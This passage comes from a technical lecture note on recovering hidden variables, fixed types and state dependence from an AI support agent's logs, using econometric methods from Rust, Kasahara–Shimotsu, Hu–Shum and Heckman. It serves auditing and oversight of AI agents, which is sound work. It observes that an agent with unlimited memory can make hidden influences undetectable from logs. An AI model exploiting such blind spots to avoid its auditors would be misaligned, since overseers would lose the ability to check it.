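where λ sets the size of the bonus. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the total, so Q(s, a) − λ log q(a) must be the same for every action. It follows that q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / λ). This is the logit formula with λ in place of σ.

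The values match too. In the engine example with λ = 0.5, an agent that always replaces a high-mileage engine gets 5.50 and no entropy bonus. An agent that replaces it with probability 0.53 gets 5.47 on average plus a bonus of 0.35. The total, 5.82, is the value of high mileage in the model with shocks. The entropy bonus equals the average benefit that the agent in that model gets from seeing the shocks before it chooses.

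Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence for whole sequences of decisions. If the shocks have mean zero and σ = λ = 1, the same payoffs and discount factor give the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models. Recorded states and actions alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

Rawat and Rust write that economists explain the randomness in an agent's choices by state variables the economists cannot observe, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning give the agent a direct preference for mixing its actions. They doubt that people care about entropy, the measure of this mixing, for its own sake. They mention that entropy could be justified as a measure of the cost of acquiring information before choosing, but this justification was worked out for single decisions rather than sequences. The entropy can also reflect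 the researcher's caution instead of the agent's preferences. In a derivation by Ziebart and colleagues that Rawat and Rust describe, the researcher considers all the policies that match the expert's average behaviour on certain features, and picks the one that assumes least beyond that.

Rawat traces the preference for mixing to the practical need to keep learning programs exploring. Developers added entropy bonuses so that the programs would not settle on one action too early. An early Bayesian method that Rawat and Rust cover uses the logit formula in a third way, treating departures from the best action as mistakes that the agent does not anticipate. This interpretation is not equivalent to the other two, because the agent plans as if it will never face a shock or make a mistake. With Rawat's payoffs and a scale of 0.5, it implies replacement probabilities of 11% and 61% instead of 10%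 and 53%.

An auditor who can rerun the agent on the same ticket can tell whether its choice was random or depended on a detail missing from the auditor's records. If the agent escalated the ticket because of such a detail, it will do so in every rerun, whereas random choices will vary between reruns.

### How a language-model agent differs from Zurcher

A language model does randomise when it chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score. Standard sampling divides the scores by a number called the temperature and applies the logit formula to the results to get each token's probability. One of Kang's lemmas implies that this is the same as adding an independent extreme-value shock to each scaled score and picking the largest. Additive extreme-value shocks therefore describe the choice of a single token accurately, unless the developer has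 modified the sampling, for instance by excluding unlikely tokens.

These shocks come from a random number generator and don't depend on the situation. An economist who interpreted the agent's logs in the usual way would treat the shocks as facts that the agent had noticed and the auditor had missed. The scores are outputs of a network trained to produce certain text, not payoffs. An action such as escalating a ticket usually takes many tokens, and many different wordings can lead to the same action. The auditor can still write the action's probability in logit form, because that form can fit any probability, but Q and σ no longer describe anything in the agent.

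There is also no reason to expect unrecorded features to have additive effects. For example, a mention of a lawyer might make the agent ignore the amount in dispute or pay closer attention to it, depending on the rest of the ticket.

Conditional independence fails in a less obvious way. The generator produces fresh randomness for every token, but the resulting text stays in the context window, which the model reads before it writes more. If the agent happens to note early on that a customer seems dishonest, it will read that note again at every later step. If the auditor's log omits the agent's notes, this one random event becomes a hidden variable that lasts for the rest of the trajectory. Two trajectories with identical recorded states can then continue differently, and the agent's earlier actions can help predict its later ones.

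When Zurcher replaced an engine, its mileage returned to zero, and in Rust's model nothing that happened before the replacement affected his later choices. A language-model agent carries its whole history forward unless the software around it shortens the text. Economists who study competing firms often limit memory in a similar way. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that the standard approach lets a firm's strategy depend only on variables that affect current payoffs, partly because this makes the models easier to solve. A language model's choices are not limited in this way, as Schmied and colleagues' experiment with random button presses showed.

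The auditor could remove the problem by defining s as the entire history. The recorded state would then include everything the agent reads, and random sampling would be the only unrecorded influence on its actions. But the auditor would almost never see the same state twice. If the agent has two possible actions at each turn and the customer has three possible replies, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible histories after eight turns, and real replies vary far more. The auditor therefore has to define s as a summary of the history, and any summary can leave out something the agent responds to.

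### What remains if the agent maximises nothing

Rust expected Zurcher to make rational decisions because he had more than 20 years' experience and a job to protect. A language-model agent may have no stable objective, but much of the framework still applies. Rawat and Rust point out that one can learn a decision rule from enough pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions are optimal. The auditor can therefore estimate conditional choice probabilities and test whether they differ across states. The product formula for trajectories also remains valid whether or not the agent has a goal, as long as each action depends only on the recorded state and fresh randomness.

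A good fit, however, is not evidence that the agent maximises anything. If a policy gives every action some chance, we can define the payoff as r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s). The Bellman equation then has the solution V(s) = 0 and Q(s, a) = r(s, a), and the logit formula returns that same policy. Rawat and Rust note that one can always construct such a payoff, and that it generally differs from the true one. An agent that followed a fixed script with some random variation would therefore fit the model perfectly, as if it were optimising.

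An auditor who doesn't assume that an agent optimises can't infer its motives from its choices. Rust observed that Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than those of the 1975 model, although each replacement cost about 25% more. Rust inferred that running costs must rise faster in the newer buses, which follows only if Zurcher was weighing costs. A later section covers when behaviour can reveal what an agent values.

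Predictions about new conditions are also no longer justified. In the two-state example, suppose the cost of replacement doubles from 0.5 to 1. Solving the equations again gives an agent that follows the model replacement probabilities of 5% at low mileage and 38% at high mileage. An agent that replaced engines out of habit would continue at 10% and 53%, although the two agents would have produced identical logs before the price change.

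Assuming that the decision-maker optimises also lets economists decide which variables to leave out. The colour of a bus affects neither costs nor future mileage, so an optimal rule ignores it, and Rust could omit it without looking at any data. An auditor of a language model can't justify omitting variables this way, because the model may respond to something as useless as the tag in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

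## When can a hidden variable that stays fixed be recovered?

Rust's conditional independence assumption rules out hidden variables that persist from one decision to the next, yet those may be the ones an auditor most wants to find. A company might run two versions of a model side by side, or add a confidential instruction to the prompt in some runs, and log neither. Economists call a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout a trajectory a type. They usually assume a small number M of types, so that the data form a finite mixture. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

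P(τ) = μ₁P₁(τ) + μ₂P₂(τ) + … + μ_M P_M(τ),

where μ₁ is the share of runs that belong to type 1, P₁(τ) is the probability that a run of type 1 produces τ, and so on. Unlimited logs would reveal the left side of this equation. Recovering the types means working out every term on the right.

### Three decisions per run

Suppose the company puts one of two confidential instructions in the support agent's prompt, each in half the runs. The agent handles several similar tickets in every run, and the software clears everything except the instruction from its context after each ticket. The agent escalates each ticket with probability 0.9 under one instruction and 0.1 under the other. Given the instruction, its decisions are independent.

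An auditor who looks at one ticket per run will see only a 50% escalation rate, which an agent choosing at random could also produce. A single decision per run helps only if the auditor already knows a lot about the types. If they knew the two escalation rates, they could solve 0.9μ + 0.1(1 − μ) = 0.5, where μ is the share of runs with the 90% instruction, and find that each instruction accounts for half the runs. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for almost all values of the known rates, one decision per run determines the shares if and only if each type can be paired with a different action that it sometimes takes. With two actions, there can therefore be at most two types.

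Two tickets per run give more information. The agent escalates both with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, and we can calculate the probabilities of the other combinations in the same way.

| | Escalates second ticket | Closes second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates first ticket | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Closes first ticket | 0.09 | 0.41 |

We call this table A. If all runs were of one type, each entry would be its row total times its column total, which is 0.25 everywhere. The rows of such a table are proportional to each other, so its rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others, is 1. With M types, the table is a sum of M such tables, so its rank is at most M. The rows of A are not proportional, so A has rank 2 and needs at least two types.

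Table A isn't enough to determine the escalation rates, however. There are three unknowns, the two rates and the share, but the table gives only two independent numbers, the overall rate of 0.5 and the 0.41. The table would be the same if the agent always escalated in 16 of every 41 runs and escalated with probability 0.18 in the other 25.

The auditor therefore looks at a third ticket and makes a new table, B, that counts only the runs in which the agent escalated it. The two tables, written as matrices, are

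A = [[0.41, 0.09], [0.09, 0.41]] and B = [[0.365, 0.045], [0.045, 0.045]].

Multiplying B by the inverse of A gives

BA⁻¹ = [[0.91, −0.09], [0.09, 0.09]].

Multiplying this matrix by the column (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.81, 0.09), which is the same column times 0.9. Multiplying it by (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.01, 0.09), which is that column times 0.1. The multipliers 0.9 and 0.1 are the matrix's eigenvalues and equal the two escalation rates. The columns are its eigenvectors and give each type's probabilities of escalating and closing. Since the overall escalation rate is 50%, the two types must be equally common.

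This works because the third decision changes the weight of each type without changing anything else. Among runs with the first instruction, the agent escalates the third ticket 90% of the time, whatever it did with the first two. Keeping only the runs with a third escalation therefore multiplies that type's contribution to the table by 0.9, and the other type's contribution by 0.1. In symbols, let K be the matrix whose columns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), let W be the diagonal matrix of shares, and let D be the diagonal matrix of third-ticket escalation rates. Writing Kᵀ for K with its rows and columns exchanged,

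A = KWKᵀ and B = KWDKᵀ, so BA⁻¹ = KDK⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of KDK⁻¹ are the entries of D, and its eigenvectors are the columns of K. The calculation requires A to be invertible, so the types must behave differently on the first two tickets. The types must also have different escalation rates on the third ticket, because otherwise B would be a multiple of A.

The auditor can partly check the assumption that decisions are independent given the type. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) points out that if the recorded situation stays the same, the order of the decisions should not affect their probability. Under this assumption, "escalate, escalate, close" and "escalate, close, escalate" both have probability 0.045 in the example. An agent of a single type that repeats its last decision with probability 0.82 would also produce table A, but it would produce "escalate, escalate, close"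 more than four times as often as "escalate, close, escalate". The auditor can reject the model if the data show a difference like this, although the cause could be the agent's memory, a hidden variable that changes or something else.

The auditor needs more runs when the types are more alike. With escalation rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent treats the first two tickets alike in 82% of runs, compared with 50% if there were one type that escalated half the time. That difference equals two standard errors at about ten runs. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the agent treats the two tickets alike in 50.5% of runs, and the auditor would need about 40,000 runs to reach the same threshold.

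Even an auditor who knew the types perfectly could not always tell which type a run belongs to. If the agent escalates all three tickets, the probability that the run has the first instruction is 0.729 / 0.730, or almost 1. If it escalates two and closes one, the probability is 0.9.

### Types that the tables cannot show

The auditor also had to assume there were at most two types. Suppose instead that the agent always escalates in 32% of runs, never escalates in another 32%, and escalates with probability 0.5 in the remaining 36%. It would escalate both of two tickets with probability 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.41, and all three of three with probability 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.125 = 0.365. Every three-ticket frequency would match the one in the original example. A two-by-two table cannot have a rank above 2, so the auditor cannot detect the extra type from A or B.

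A fourth ticket would distinguish these two explanations. The agent would escalate all four tickets in 32.8% of runs with the two original types and 34.3% with the three new ones. For yes-or-no decisions on tickets that all look alike, 2M − 1 decisions per run are enough to recover M types with different rates, so three decisions are enough for two types and five for three types.

Differences between tickets can reduce the number of decisions needed, because each sequence of recorded features, such as high, low, high, gives another set of frequencies that the same unknown rules must produce. The standard results are in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009). In the simplest case, three decisions are enough if the features take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough.

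An earlier version, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), gives the details. Let λᵐ(x) be the probability that type m escalates a ticket with features x. The auditor picks M − 1 values of x and forms a matrix L with one row per type:

row m of L = (1, λᵐ(x₁), …, λᵐ(x_{M−1})).

The rank condition requires L to have rank M for some choice of those values. Suppose three types escalate high-amount and low-amount tickets with probabilities (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1). The second type's rates are halfway between those of the other two, so L has rank 2 and the condition fails. On any one ticket, the second type looks the same as an equal mixture of the other two. If its rates were (0.5, 0.1) instead, L would have rank 3. Two amounts would then be enough to recover the three types from three decisions, instead of the five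 needed when all tickets look alike.

The theorem also requires that, for some value of x, the probability that a run starts with x and an escalation is different for every type. Without this condition, it needs four decisions instead of three.

This simple case also assumes that the type affects the agent's choices but not how the features change from one ticket to the next. The auditor can then estimate the probabilities of those changes from the logs and divide each trajectory's probability by them, which leaves a mixture of products of choice probabilities, as in the first example. The assumption would fail if the confidential instruction made the agent ruder, because customers would then reply differently.

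### When the last step affects the next

So far, the agent's earlier decisions have had no direct effect on its later ones. Suppose now that the software leaves the previous decision in the prompt. Let Xₜ stand for everything the auditor records at step t, including the action, and suppose that it can take r values. For each type z, let

k_z(x, x′) = P(Xₜ = x′ | Xₜ₋₁ = x, type z).

This is a first-order Markov process, which means that, given the type, the next step depends only on the current one.

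Kasahara and Shimotsu handle this case with six steps. They select trajectories in which steps 1, 3 and 5 all have the same value x. Because each step depends only on the one before it, steps 2, 4 and 6 are then independent given the type, so the three-decision method applies to them. The rank condition now requires the types to differ enough in how often they go from x to various other values and straight back. The types must also all have different probabilities of moving from x to some value x′. Repeating the analysis for every x gives each type's behaviour after every value.

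Many economists have relied on this theorem, but Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the last step. Types are numbered arbitrarily, so the analysis for each x may number them differently. The auditor gets a list of rules for each x but can't tell which rules belong to the same type across values of x.

One of their simulations, translated to the support agent, shows how much this matters. Analysing the tickets that follow a closed ticket gives escalation rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and analysing those that follow an escalation gives 0.3 and 0.7. In the simulation, one type has a rate of 0.8 after closing a ticket and 0.3 after escalating one, so it tends to alternate. The other has rates of 0.2 and 0.7, so it tends to repeat its last decision. If the auditor instead pairs 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.3, the agent appears to have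 a strict type and a lenient type, neither of which is much affected by its last decision.

In a related theorem, Hu and Shum had matched the rules by assuming that the auditor knows in advance how the types rank after each value. Higgins and Jochmans show that the rules can be matched using the data instead. The type stays the same throughout a run, so runs that pass through both situations link the two lists. In the simulated example, the agent escalates the next two tickets in 17% of the runs that start with a closed ticket if the pairing is correct, whereas the wrong pairing would give 23%.

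Their general argument uses only four steps. For each x, let P_x be the table of joint probabilities for steps 1 and 3 when step 2 equals x. Given the type and the middle step, what came before is independent of what comes after, so P_x has the same structure as A:

P_x = K_x L_xᵀ.

Column z of K_x contains type z's probabilities for the next step after x. Column z of L_x contains the joint probabilities of type z, each possible first step and x as the second step. Now fix two middle steps, x and x′, and tabulate steps 1 and 4:

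P_{x,x′} = K_{x′} D_{x,x′} L_xᵀ,

where D_{x,x′} is a diagonal matrix containing k_z(x, x′) for each type. When x and x′ are equal, comparing the two tables gives the eigenvalues k_z(x, x), as comparing B with A did before. When x and x′ differ, the second table connects the rules after x with the rules after x′. If the auditor has numbered the types consistently, removing K_{x′} and L_xᵀ from the product leaves a diagonal matrix. If not, the nonzero entries are off the diagonal, and their positions show how to renumber the types.

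The rank condition, one of the theorem's three conditions, is that every P_x has rank M, the number of types. This implies that no type's next-step probabilities after x are a weighted combination of the other types'. P_x has r rows, so r must be at least M.

The distinctness condition requires that, for every x and every pair of types, some walk from x back to x has a different probability under the two types. The walk can pass through other states. In one of the paper's examples, both types stay at state 3 with probability 0.2, which does not distinguish them. But going from state 3 to state 1 and back has probability 0.2 × 0 = 0 for one type and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the other.

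The remaining condition, which makes the matching possible, is that some value x₀ is connected to every other value by a walk that every type has a positive probability of taking. The walk can go from x₀ to the other value or the reverse. If an agent's two types never visit the same situations, no trajectories can link the lists.

Recording more about each step makes these conditions easier to meet. Higgins and Jochmans give an example with a binary choice and a binary feature, where r is 4. Suppose the type affects only the choice, and both values of the feature keep occurring. Then the types' next-step probabilities are independent as long as the types choose differently at one value of the feature. So the probabilities can be independent even if a hidden instruction changes only how the agent treats high-amount tickets.

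These theorems apply to language-model agents only if the auditor can limit what the agent remembers. If each step depends on the previous p steps, the four-step argument needs 3 + p steps. When an agent reads the whole conversation before each decision, p grows with the conversation, so even a longer trajectory never has enough steps. The auditor can apply the theorems with more confidence when a hidden instruction or model version stays the same over many separate conversations and the agent keeps no memory between them. Each conversation can then count as one step, and the independence assumed in the first example is reasonable.

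### Counting the types

If the rank condition holds, the number of types equals the rank of P_x, so the auditor does not need to know it beforehand. Higgins and Jochmans also describe the rank condition as directly testable, but this is true only if the auditor already knows the number of types. Otherwise, the auditor can't rule out types beyond those the table can show. The three-type example above passes every rank check that a two-type agent would pass. In general, the data identify only a lower bound on the number of types, as Bunting (2023) notes in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*.

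Longer trajectories raise the limit. The auditor can divide each trajectory into an earlier and a later part and tabulate whole sequences instead of single steps. With T steps, the method can recover at most

r^((T−2)/2) types if T is even, and r^((T−3)/2) if T is odd.

With binary data, at most two types can be recovered from four steps, four types from six steps and eight types from eight steps. A fifth step doesn't raise this limit, but it makes the estimates more precise. Higgins and Jochmans simulated 500 trajectories from the alternating and repeating types, with a true share of 40% for the alternating type. The standard deviation of the estimated share was 6.8 percentage points with four steps and 4.6 with five.

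They estimated these quantities with the EM algorithm, which avoids inverting noisy tables. It starts with a guess at the types' rules and shares, then calculates the probability that each run belongs to each type. It re-estimates the rules and shares with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so they ran it from several starting points.

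With finite data, noise gives almost every table full rank, so the auditor needs another way to choose the number of types. Ahn and Kasahara (2026), in *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity*, use the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of choosing the true number with this criterion approaches 1 as the sample grows. They used it to select two types in monthly records of whether American adults were employed, unemployed or out of the labour force. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) also develops likelihood-ratio tests, which assess whether an additional type improves the fit by more than chance would.

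### Types that vary continuously

Some hidden variables can take a different value in every run instead of dividing runs into a few groups. For example, a company might give each run its own numerical setting for how cautious the agent should be. If p is the escalation rate in a run and all tickets look alike, observing three tickets per run determines only the averages of p, p² and p³ across runs. Many different distributions of p share those three averages, and the same problem remains with any fixed number of tickets per run.

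Bunting shows that a recorded feature that varies continuously can close it. Let b be the hidden type and P(a | x, b) the probability of action a given features x and type b. Let ν be the difference between two candidate distributions of b. The key condition, called injectivity, is that

if ∫ P(a | x, b) dν(b) = 0 for every a and x, then ν = 0.

Two different distributions of types must produce different choice frequencies for some value of the features. With finitely many types, this reduces to a rank condition like the one on L. Bunting derives this condition from assumptions about the decision-maker instead of assuming it. He also shows that, under these assumptions, the number of types is identified if it is finite.

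The assumptions are strong. The agent must maximise discounted payoffs with a known discount factor, and the payoff shocks must have the extreme-value distribution. Payoffs must be linear in the recorded features. The type sets some of the coefficients but can't affect how the features change. Bunting applies the model to taxi drivers deciding when to end a shift, where drivers may differ in how much they value extra earnings. Economists have some reason to describe a driver this way, but an auditor can't assume the same of a language model.

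### Removing the types without recovering them

Sometimes the auditor only needs to prevent hidden types from distorting the answer to another question, such as whether escalating one ticket makes the agent more likely to escalate the next. Economists have a method for this that makes no assumption about how many types there are or how common each one is. Suppose that the probability of escalation is

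1 / (1 + exp(−(α + γy))),

where y is 1 if the agent escalated the previous ticket and 0 if it closed it. The hidden α varies from run to run, while γ is the same in every run. Write p₀ for the escalation probability after a closed ticket and p₁ for the probability after an escalated one. Now compare two sequences that both start with a closed ticket:

- close, close, escalate, escalate, with probability (1 − p₀) × p₀ × p₁ after the first decision
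- close, escalate, close, escalate, with probability p₀ × (1 − p₁) × p₀ after the first decision

The ratio of these probabilities is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)], which equals exp(γ) and does not depend on the hidden α. Since the ratio is the same for every type, it is also the same in the pooled logs, and the auditor can estimate γ by counting the two sequences. Both sequences have the same first decision, last decision and number of escalations. Among sequences that share these three values, the probability of each sequence depends on γ but not on α, so the three values together are a sufficient statistic for α.

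This version suits an agent that doesn't plan ahead. If the agent plans, its type also affects how it values the future, which could stop the type from cancelling out. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, prove that the method still works if the type and the past decisions enter the current payoff separately. If the payoff depends only on the last decision, the same quantities are identified whether or not the agent plans. If the payoff also depends on how long the agent has stuck with a choice, planning makes some quantities unrecoverable. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the approach to recorded features that respond to earlier choices, and studies how many periods it then needs.

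The method relies heavily on the logit formula and on γ being the same for all types. In Higgins and Jochmans's simulation, γ differs between the alternating and repeating types, because escalating a ticket makes the alternating type less likely to escalate the next one and the repeating type more likely to. The count would then produce a single number that describes neither type.

Even when the assumptions hold, the effect of the last decision on the agent's behaviour depends on α as well as γ. If γ is 1, escalating the previous ticket raises the probability of escalating the next one from 0.50 to 0.73 when α is 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 when α is 3. To calculate an average effect or predict what would happen under new conditions, the auditor needs the distribution of α, which this method does not recover.

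### Groups without names

When recovery succeeds, the auditor learns how many groups there are, how common each one is and what rule each follows, but not which variable separates them. Ahn and Kasahara number their types from the least to the most common, but any other order would fit the data equally well.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) gives an example, using yearly records of whether farmland owners planted corn or soybeans on each field. The paper divides the fields into three types, ordered and labelled by how often corn follows corn. It suggests that fields may differ in their soil or in how much their owners value future income. Either difference could produce such groups, and the planting rules alone do not identify the cause.

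An auditor can get named groups by starting with a list of strategies. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) studies language models playing a repeated game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise four standard strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, and applied them to the models' games. However, a classifier that can choose only among those four strategies will assign one of them even to a model that follows a fifth.

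The number of groups can also differ from the number of values the hidden variable takes. If the company used ten confidential instructions but the agent responded to them in only two ways, the auditor would find two groups. If it used two instructions and two model versions, and each combination produced a different rule, the auditor would find four. In the original example, the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 could come from two model versions instead of two instructions, and the logs would be identical.

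## How can a changing hidden variable be told from the agent's memory?

A type stays fixed for a whole run, but many hidden variables change during it. For example, the support agent's prompt might state before each ticket how busy the human staff are, and the company's log might leave this out. *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) proves that five consecutive periods of data can be enough to recover such a variable, which means learning how it changes and how the agent behaves at each of its values. Four periods are enough if the process is stationary, meaning that the same probabilities govern every step.

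An agent that remembers its own decisions can behave as if it were responding to a changing hidden variable. If it escalates several tickets in a row, it may be responding to staff having time to spare throughout, or it may be following its own earlier decisions. Hu and Shum can distinguish these explanations only because they limit how much the agent remembers.

### The past as instrument, the future as measurement

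Suppose for now that the agent's decision depends only on whether the staff are busy at that moment. The auditor can then apply the three-decision method for types to three consecutive tickets, because the three decisions are independent given whether the staff were busy at the second ticket. The auditor tabulates the first decision against the third, makes the same table for runs in which the agent escalated the second ticket, and compares the two tables as before. The eigenvalues from this comparison are the agent's escalation rates when the staff are busy and when they are free.

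In this calculation, the first decision is an instrument, a recorded variable that shifts the probabilities of the hidden values but has no other connection to the later decisions. The third decision is a noisy measurement of the hidden value, because staff who are busy now will probably still be busy at the next ticket.

If the agent also reads its previous decision, the first decision influences the second directly and the independence fails. Hu and Shum deal with this by adding a fourth ticket and holding the two middle decisions fixed. Let v be the decision on ticket 2 and w the decision on ticket 3. For each v and w, the auditor makes a table N(w, v) with a column for each possible decision on ticket 1 and a row for each possible decision on ticket 4. An entry is the probability that the agent decides w on ticket 3 and then makes the row's decision, given v and the column's decision.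 If there are as many possible decisions as hidden values, the table is a product of three square matrices:

N(w, v) = F(w) D(w, v) G(v).

Each column of G(v) contains the probabilities of the hidden values at ticket 3, given v and one possible decision on ticket 1. The diagonal matrix D(w, v) contains the probability of deciding w after v, for each hidden value. Each column of F(w) contains the probabilities of the decisions on ticket 4, given w and one hidden value at ticket 3.

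Write 1 for escalating and 0 for closing. Because G(v) does not depend on w, the auditor can cancel it by combining two tables with the same v:

R₁ = N(1, 1) N(0, 1)⁻¹ = F(1) D(1, 1) D(0, 1)⁻¹ F(0)⁻¹

R₀ = N(1, 0) N(0, 0)⁻¹ = F(1) D(1, 0) D(0, 0)⁻¹ F(0)⁻¹

Multiplying R₁ by the inverse of R₀ then cancels F(0) and leaves

R₁R₀⁻¹ = F(1) Δ F(1)⁻¹,

where Δ is diagonal. The auditor can calculate the left side from the logs. Its eigenvectors, scaled so that each sums to 1, are the columns of F(1). Its eigenvalue for hidden value x is

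Δₓ = [P(1 | 1, x) / P(0 | 1, x)] / [P(1 | 0, x) / P(0 | 0, x)],

where P(w | v, x) is the probability of deciding w after v when the hidden value is x. This is the factor by which a previous escalation multiplies the odds of another. In one of Hu and Shum's simulations, translated to the support agent, one hidden value makes the agent escalate with probability 0.95 after an escalation and 0.05 after a closed ticket. The other gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The eigenvalues are therefore 361 and 1.5.

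F converts hidden values into predictions of the next decision, so its inverse converts observed decisions into probabilities of hidden values. The auditor can use this inverse to work out how the hidden variable changes between tickets 2 and 3 if F is known for both. If the process is stationary, F is the same for both. Otherwise the auditor has to repeat the calculation one ticket earlier, which is why the general result needs a fifth period.

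Even when the theorem applies, the estimates can be imprecise. Hu and Shum simulated 50,000 trajectories and estimated one transition probability of about 0.30 with a standard error of 0.134. When they also used the true hidden values, the standard error was 0.010.

### What the argument assumes

The recorded and hidden variables must together form a first-order Markov process. Hu and Shum also assume limited feedback, which means that, given the previous record and the current hidden value, the previous hidden value has no separate effect on the current record. This assumption would fail if a customer's new message depended on how busy the staff had been one ticket earlier. The hidden variable can still depend on its own past and on what the agent did.

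The matrices must also be invertible. For F, this is the earlier rank condition, applied to hidden values instead of types. For the tables, invertibility also requires that the first decision carry some information about the hidden value two tickets later. If the staff's workload were redrawn at random before every ticket, the past could not serve as an instrument. The auditor can at least check whether the tables are invertible, because they contain only observed frequencies.

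When the hidden variable is continuous, linear operators replace the matrices and must be one-to-one, which is the injectivity condition Bunting uses for continuous types. Purely discrete records cannot meet this condition, because they give the auditor only finitely many probabilities to match, while a distribution over a continuous range has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Hu and Shum explain in their 2008 draft that the auditor then needs a continuous record, such as a bus's mileage, or further assumptions about the agent's rule.

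The theorem requires the eigenvalues to be distinct, and this fails if the agent ignores its previous decision. Δₓ is then 1 for every hidden value, so the decomposition cannot separate the hidden values. The theorem does not cover the simple case above, although the three-ticket method does. Recording ticket features as well does not help if the hidden variable affects only the agent's choice and the agent responds only to the current ticket, because the choice probabilities then cancel out of the ratio.

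Hu and Shum illustrate this with two versions of Zurcher's problem. The conditions hold in the first, where the hidden variable changes the miles the bus will cover, as the state of the roads might, but fail in the second, where it changes the benefit of keeping an engine but not the miles. Auditors mostly want to find variables like the one in the second version, which influence choices but leave no other trace in the records.

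Hu and Shum use a monotonicity condition to fix the labels of the hidden values, so that those found after an escalation can be matched with those found after a closure. They assume that some known summary of the next record, such as its mean, always rises with the hidden value. For the support agent, the auditor might assume that free staff always make the next escalation more likely. *Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables* (Higgins and Jochmans, 2025) proves that the process can be recovered, with the labels left arbitrary, from four or more consecutive observations if the probabilities governing each step stay the same over time.

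### State dependence

Economists use the term state dependence for the rival explanation, in which a past choice itself changes later ones. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the dependence true if an otherwise identical person with a different past would now behave differently. It is spurious if past choices only reflect something about the person that is missing from the data.

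Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns. In each period, people draw a ball from their own urns and put it back, and a red ball means some event happens to them, such as getting a job. If all the urns have the same contents, past draws don't help to predict later ones. If the contents differ from person to person but never change, past draws do help, because they show what kind of urn the person has, which corresponds to a type. If every red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn, there is state dependence. Finally, if someone replaces part of each urn's contents at random between draws, whatever its owner drew, past draws are informative but become less so with time, as with a hidden variable that changes.

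Heckman fitted models that combine these possibilities to the work histories of married women. For women past their childbearing years, a model that ignored hidden differences between women overstated the effect of recent work on current employment about tenfold, estimating it at 1.46 instead of 0.136. It also predicted too few women who always worked or never did. For women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found no clear effect of recent work, and the hidden differences were better described as changing gradually than as fixed.

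The same ambiguity arises with the support agent's two confidential instructions. Consider an agent that has no such instruction, but escalates its first ticket half the time and then repeats its last decision with probability 0.82. Over two tickets, it produces the same frequencies as an equal mixture of agents that escalate each ticket with probability 0.9 and agents that do so with probability 0.1.

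A third ticket distinguishes the repeating agent from the mixture. The repeating agent escalates three tickets in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.82² = 0.336, compared with 0.365 for the mixture. Like Heckman's model without hidden differences, it produces too few unbroken sequences. The auditor would need about 1,100 runs for that difference to equal two standard errors. About 100 runs are enough if the auditor instead counts those in which the second decision differs from both the first and the third, which make up 9% of runs under the mixture and 3.2% under repetition.

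### An agent with unlimited memory

An agent that remembers more than its last decision can match the mixture exactly. Let d be the number of tickets it has escalated so far minus the number it has closed. Suppose it escalates the next ticket with probability

(0.9 × 9ᵈ + 0.1) / (9ᵈ + 1).

This gives an escalation probability of 0.5 for the first ticket, 0.82 after one escalation, 0.89 after two, and 0.5 again after one escalation and one non-escalation. The agent therefore escalates the first three tickets with probability 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365, the same as the mixture. The formula is the prediction that an observer who knew both rates would make for the next ticket, after using the history to calculate how likely each instruction is. An agent that escalates with these probabilities produces every sequence, of any length, with the same probability as the mixture does.

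This construction works for any hidden variable, fixed or changing. The probability of any sequence of decisions is the product of each decision's probability given everything before it. An agent that remembers the whole sequence could therefore make each decision with that probability and produce the same logs without the hidden variable.

A well-known example of such memory is Pólya's urn, the classic version of Heckman's third scheme, in which each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. Starting from one red ball and one black ball, the probability of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Urns that never change give the same probability for this and every other sequence if the share of red balls is uniformly distributed across people. Heckman suggests looking for state dependence by checking whether one person's probabilities change over a lifetime. This check detects state dependence in an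 urn that gains only red balls, but it would miss it in Pólya's urn or the counting agent, because their long records each look as if they came from a fixed probability. The counting agent would also pass the earlier check that the order of decisions does not matter.

Every theorem that recovers a hidden variable from logs therefore assumes a limit on the agent's memory. Hu and Shum limit it to one step, while Higgins and Jochmans allow more steps if the trajectories are also longer. An auditor can test a particular limit, as a later section explains, but cannot rule out, from any log, a memory that spans the whole trajectory. An agent with a long context window may well have such a memory.

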